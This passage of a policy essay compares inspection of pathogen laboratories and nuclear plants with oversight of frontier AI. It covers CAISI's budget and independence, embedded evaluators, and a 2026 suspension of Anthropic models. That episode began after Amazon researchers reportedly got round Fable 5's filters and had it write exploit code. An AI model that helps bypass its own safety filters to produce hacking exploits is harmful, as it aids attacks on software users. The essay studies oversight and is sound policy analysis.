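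No public source has both the number of accidents at government and private laboratories and the amount of dangerous work each did, so the two can't be compared fairly. The 2002 law on select agents keeps much information about individual laboratories secret. Private laboratories that work on unlisted microbes without federal money have no general duty to report accidents to a biosafety agency. A careful laboratory that reports every needle-stick can look worse than one that hides an infection. Journalists and legislators may uncover more at civilian government laboratories than at private ones, but military secrecy can hide an accident for years.

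We therefore can't tell from the record whether states contain pathogens better or worse than companies do, only that state ownership alone doesn't make a lab safe.

### When a government inspects itself

Inspectors may hesitate to close a laboratory that belongs to their own department, because closing it would embarrass the department and interrupt work its leaders want done. At Pirbright, the environment department licensed and inspected the site and also paid for research there. A review after the outbreak recommended moving the inspections to Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the government did so.

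The American rules on pathogens are also looser for public bodies than for private ones. The FBI runs a background check on a private institution that wants to hold select agents, but not on government agencies or accredited public universities. Anderson-Samways and Acharya explain that the law presumes public institutions already have similar security. Staff at these institutions still need individual clearance, which limits the exemption, but the presumption looks weak after the accidents at the CDC and Dugway.

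Military laboratories get less outside scrutiny. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that FSAP typically leaves inspections of them to two Army bodies, the inspector general and the medical command. The Defense Department adds its own stricter rules, known as biosurety. Despite these rules, Dugway shipped live anthrax for years, and an Army investigation later criticised the site's leaders for complacency.

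FSAP has its own conflict of interest, because the CDC and the Agriculture Department run it and both have laboratories that it regulates. Since 2012, the Agriculture Department has led inspections of the CDC's laboratories. That is better than letting the CDC inspect itself, but in 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw.

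Congress applied a more thorough remedy to nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission built bombs, promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave the licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress did not extend the new commission's authority to most of the weapons plants, which continued to police themselves. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes. The contractor that ran it pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million.

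A government that ran an AI facility would need a similar separation. The inspectors should work for a different agency from the one that wants the models, and should be able to report to Congress without the facility's permission. They would also need security clearances, so that the project couldn't refuse them access on grounds of secrecy. These inspectors might be the only outside check on a secret state project, whereas a private company has a regulator, competitors and customers that it doesn't control.

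### Expertise and money

FSAP shows that a government can hire competent inspectors for difficult science. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that FSAP's inspectors usually have strong technical knowledge, though they need more continuous training. One former official told them that inspectors often cannot keep up with the latest research. British inspectors get more advice from outside experts, and the Government Accountability Office has suggested that FSAP learn from this.

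Hiring inspectors is harder for AI than for biology. Governments fund much of biology research and run important laboratories, so a microbiologist who becomes an inspector probably gives up less pay than an AI researcher would. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector and that he wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop.

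CAISI, the government's testing body for frontier models, has a budget of about $15 million for 2026. This combines a $10 million appropriation with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A CNN report carried by KEYT puts its staff at roughly 30. At the $400,000 that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 37 people and leave almost nothing for computers. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35A fighter, to do the work set out for it in the administration's AI plan.

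Britain's AISI has nearly six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported findings privately. Transformer says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its larger problem is that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to listen to it.

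CAISI has also had little independence. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

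Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A joint assessment with AISI of a Chinese model did appear in July. A regulator whose findings the White House can keep private gives the public little assurance, even if some people are right that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

Congress could fix the budget fairly easily by charging the companies, as it has charged drug manufacturers since 1992 to pay for reviewers at the FDA. If five developers shared the $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI, each would pay $20 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computers. The law should set the fee in advance, so that a developer could not punish a strict reviewer by withholding it. A House bill that would give CAISI a legal basis would raise its funding to only $20 million,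 the most that a House spending ceiling allowed.

### When the deadline comes first

Even a well-funded regulator could be too slow, because developers release new models every few months while government reviews can take years. Sexton gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, long after Europeans and Asians had begun using it.

Suppose a tester finds a possible way round a model's safeguards on day 28 of a 30-day review, and needs two more weeks to learn how serious it is. Under President Trump's voluntary order, the company may release the model anyway, so it can gain by giving testers difficult material late. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory has to wait until the government has finished its review.

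Deadlines can also change what reviewers decide. When Congress introduced the FDA's fees, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before these dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but the possibility is worrying for AI, where a hurried approval could let a developer publish weights that nobody can take back.

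A law could let the regulator extend a review once, for a fixed period, if the regulator named the unfinished test and explained why the result mattered. The law should also pause the deadline when a company is late with records or changes the model. These rules would help only if the regulator had enough testers to finish in the extra time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside organisations could supply some of the expertise that governments lack. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the testing organisation METR had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

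In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside them. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Such evaluators can examine a model during development, and they see the company's records as well as its finished product. CAISI, with 30 people, would struggle to do the same. But there are few of these evaluators too, and METR is working at both companies, so a government that hired METR's staff would gain expertise but weaken the present arrangement.

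The comparison with bank examiners leaves out the most important difference, which is that examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change. They don't need publicity, and they publish even less than METR does because American law keeps most of their findings confidential. METR has no such authority behind it. If a company ignores its advice, METR's main recourse is to tell the public, so a redaction or a delay weakens it much more than it would weaken a regulator. METR also has no legal right to stay in the company's building.

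Regulators can also fail to use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. A good AI regulator would need the access that METR has, the legal powers of a bank supervisor, and officials willing to use them.

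### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government acted forcefully in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got round Fable's filters (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The warning was more credible than a rival's would have been because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. However, Amazon also develops models. It is unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests.

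Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. a Commerce Department letter barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

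Anthropic and the government disagree about almost everything that led to the letter. Anthropic's account comes mainly from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from sources close to the company. The government's account comes from Sacks and from officials who spoke to reporters, including the sources for FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

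| Question | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | A few minor software flaws that other public models could also find | The full hacking abilities of the stronger version |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No; it never refused to fix a problem | Yes; Amodei would neither fix the model nor withdraw it |
| Was Anthropic hard to reach? | No; its executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Yes; staff said Amodei was at a wellness retreat |
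| What evidence did officials share? | Only spoken evidence, with no details in the letter | Officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough |
| Why use export controls? | A misunderstanding | A last resort after hours of requests |

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but he did not say what standard the model had met.

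Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though this meant refusing harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

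Anthropic's account of the technical danger is stronger than the government's, based on what both have published. Anthropic named the models it compared, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test, while the government has released no contrary evidence. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a great deal to lose, and CAISI has not published its own view. The new filter also shows there was something to fix. The two sides disagree about whether Amodei refused to fix it on 12 June, and their own statements are the only evidence.

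### Arbitrary power and the case for a statute

Even if the danger was real, the procedure was poor. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but that its results had little influence on a decision driven by presidential advisers and business leaders.

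The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet the letter's restrictions covered nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question to a model never receives its weights or code, so calling the exchange an export stretches the term considerably. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but uncertain. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators doubted the existing law was enough. A company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

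Critics suspected that the administration issued the June order because of a grudge against Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable. That would explain the different treatment without a grudge, but the government published no test that would let anyone check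 the claim.

The order could also have made people less safe. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that companies might become less open with the government if disclosure could lead to a shutdown. Abroad, several politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, and said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

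The episode made the voluntary procedure in the president's June order harder to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. An official had already told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government first. A developer that expects a shutdown if it declines a review is in nearly the same position as one that needs a licence, except that it has no published standards to meet, no deadline that binds officials and no clear right of appeal.

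Opponents of licensing see the events of June as evidence of how officials would use the power. They can add that a statute would give the next administration a firmer legal basis for the same behaviour. Supporters reply that the government has already shown it will block models without a statute, so Congress can decide only whether rules govern that power. Anthropic took the same position on the night it lost its models, repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Concern about improvised orders was bipartisan at the July hearing, where Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

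The supporters have the better argument, provided the statute limits officials as well as companies. It should require officials to issue a written technical finding before any suspension, or within a few days afterward in an emergency. The company should see the evidence, apart from secrets that a judge could examine privately. Officials should have to apply the same test to rival models with similar abilities. An order should expire unless officials renew it with new reasons. The FRONTIER Act contains several of these protections.

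No statute could make the regulator fully independent. Sexton warns that giving CAISI the power to approve releases would also give the White House a way to interfere with them, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss some agency heads whom Congress tried to protect. But Congress could require CAISI's technical staff to sign the finding behind each order and let a judge read it. A president who wanted to punish a company would then need the staff to sign a false report, or would have to defend in court an order that their report did not support.
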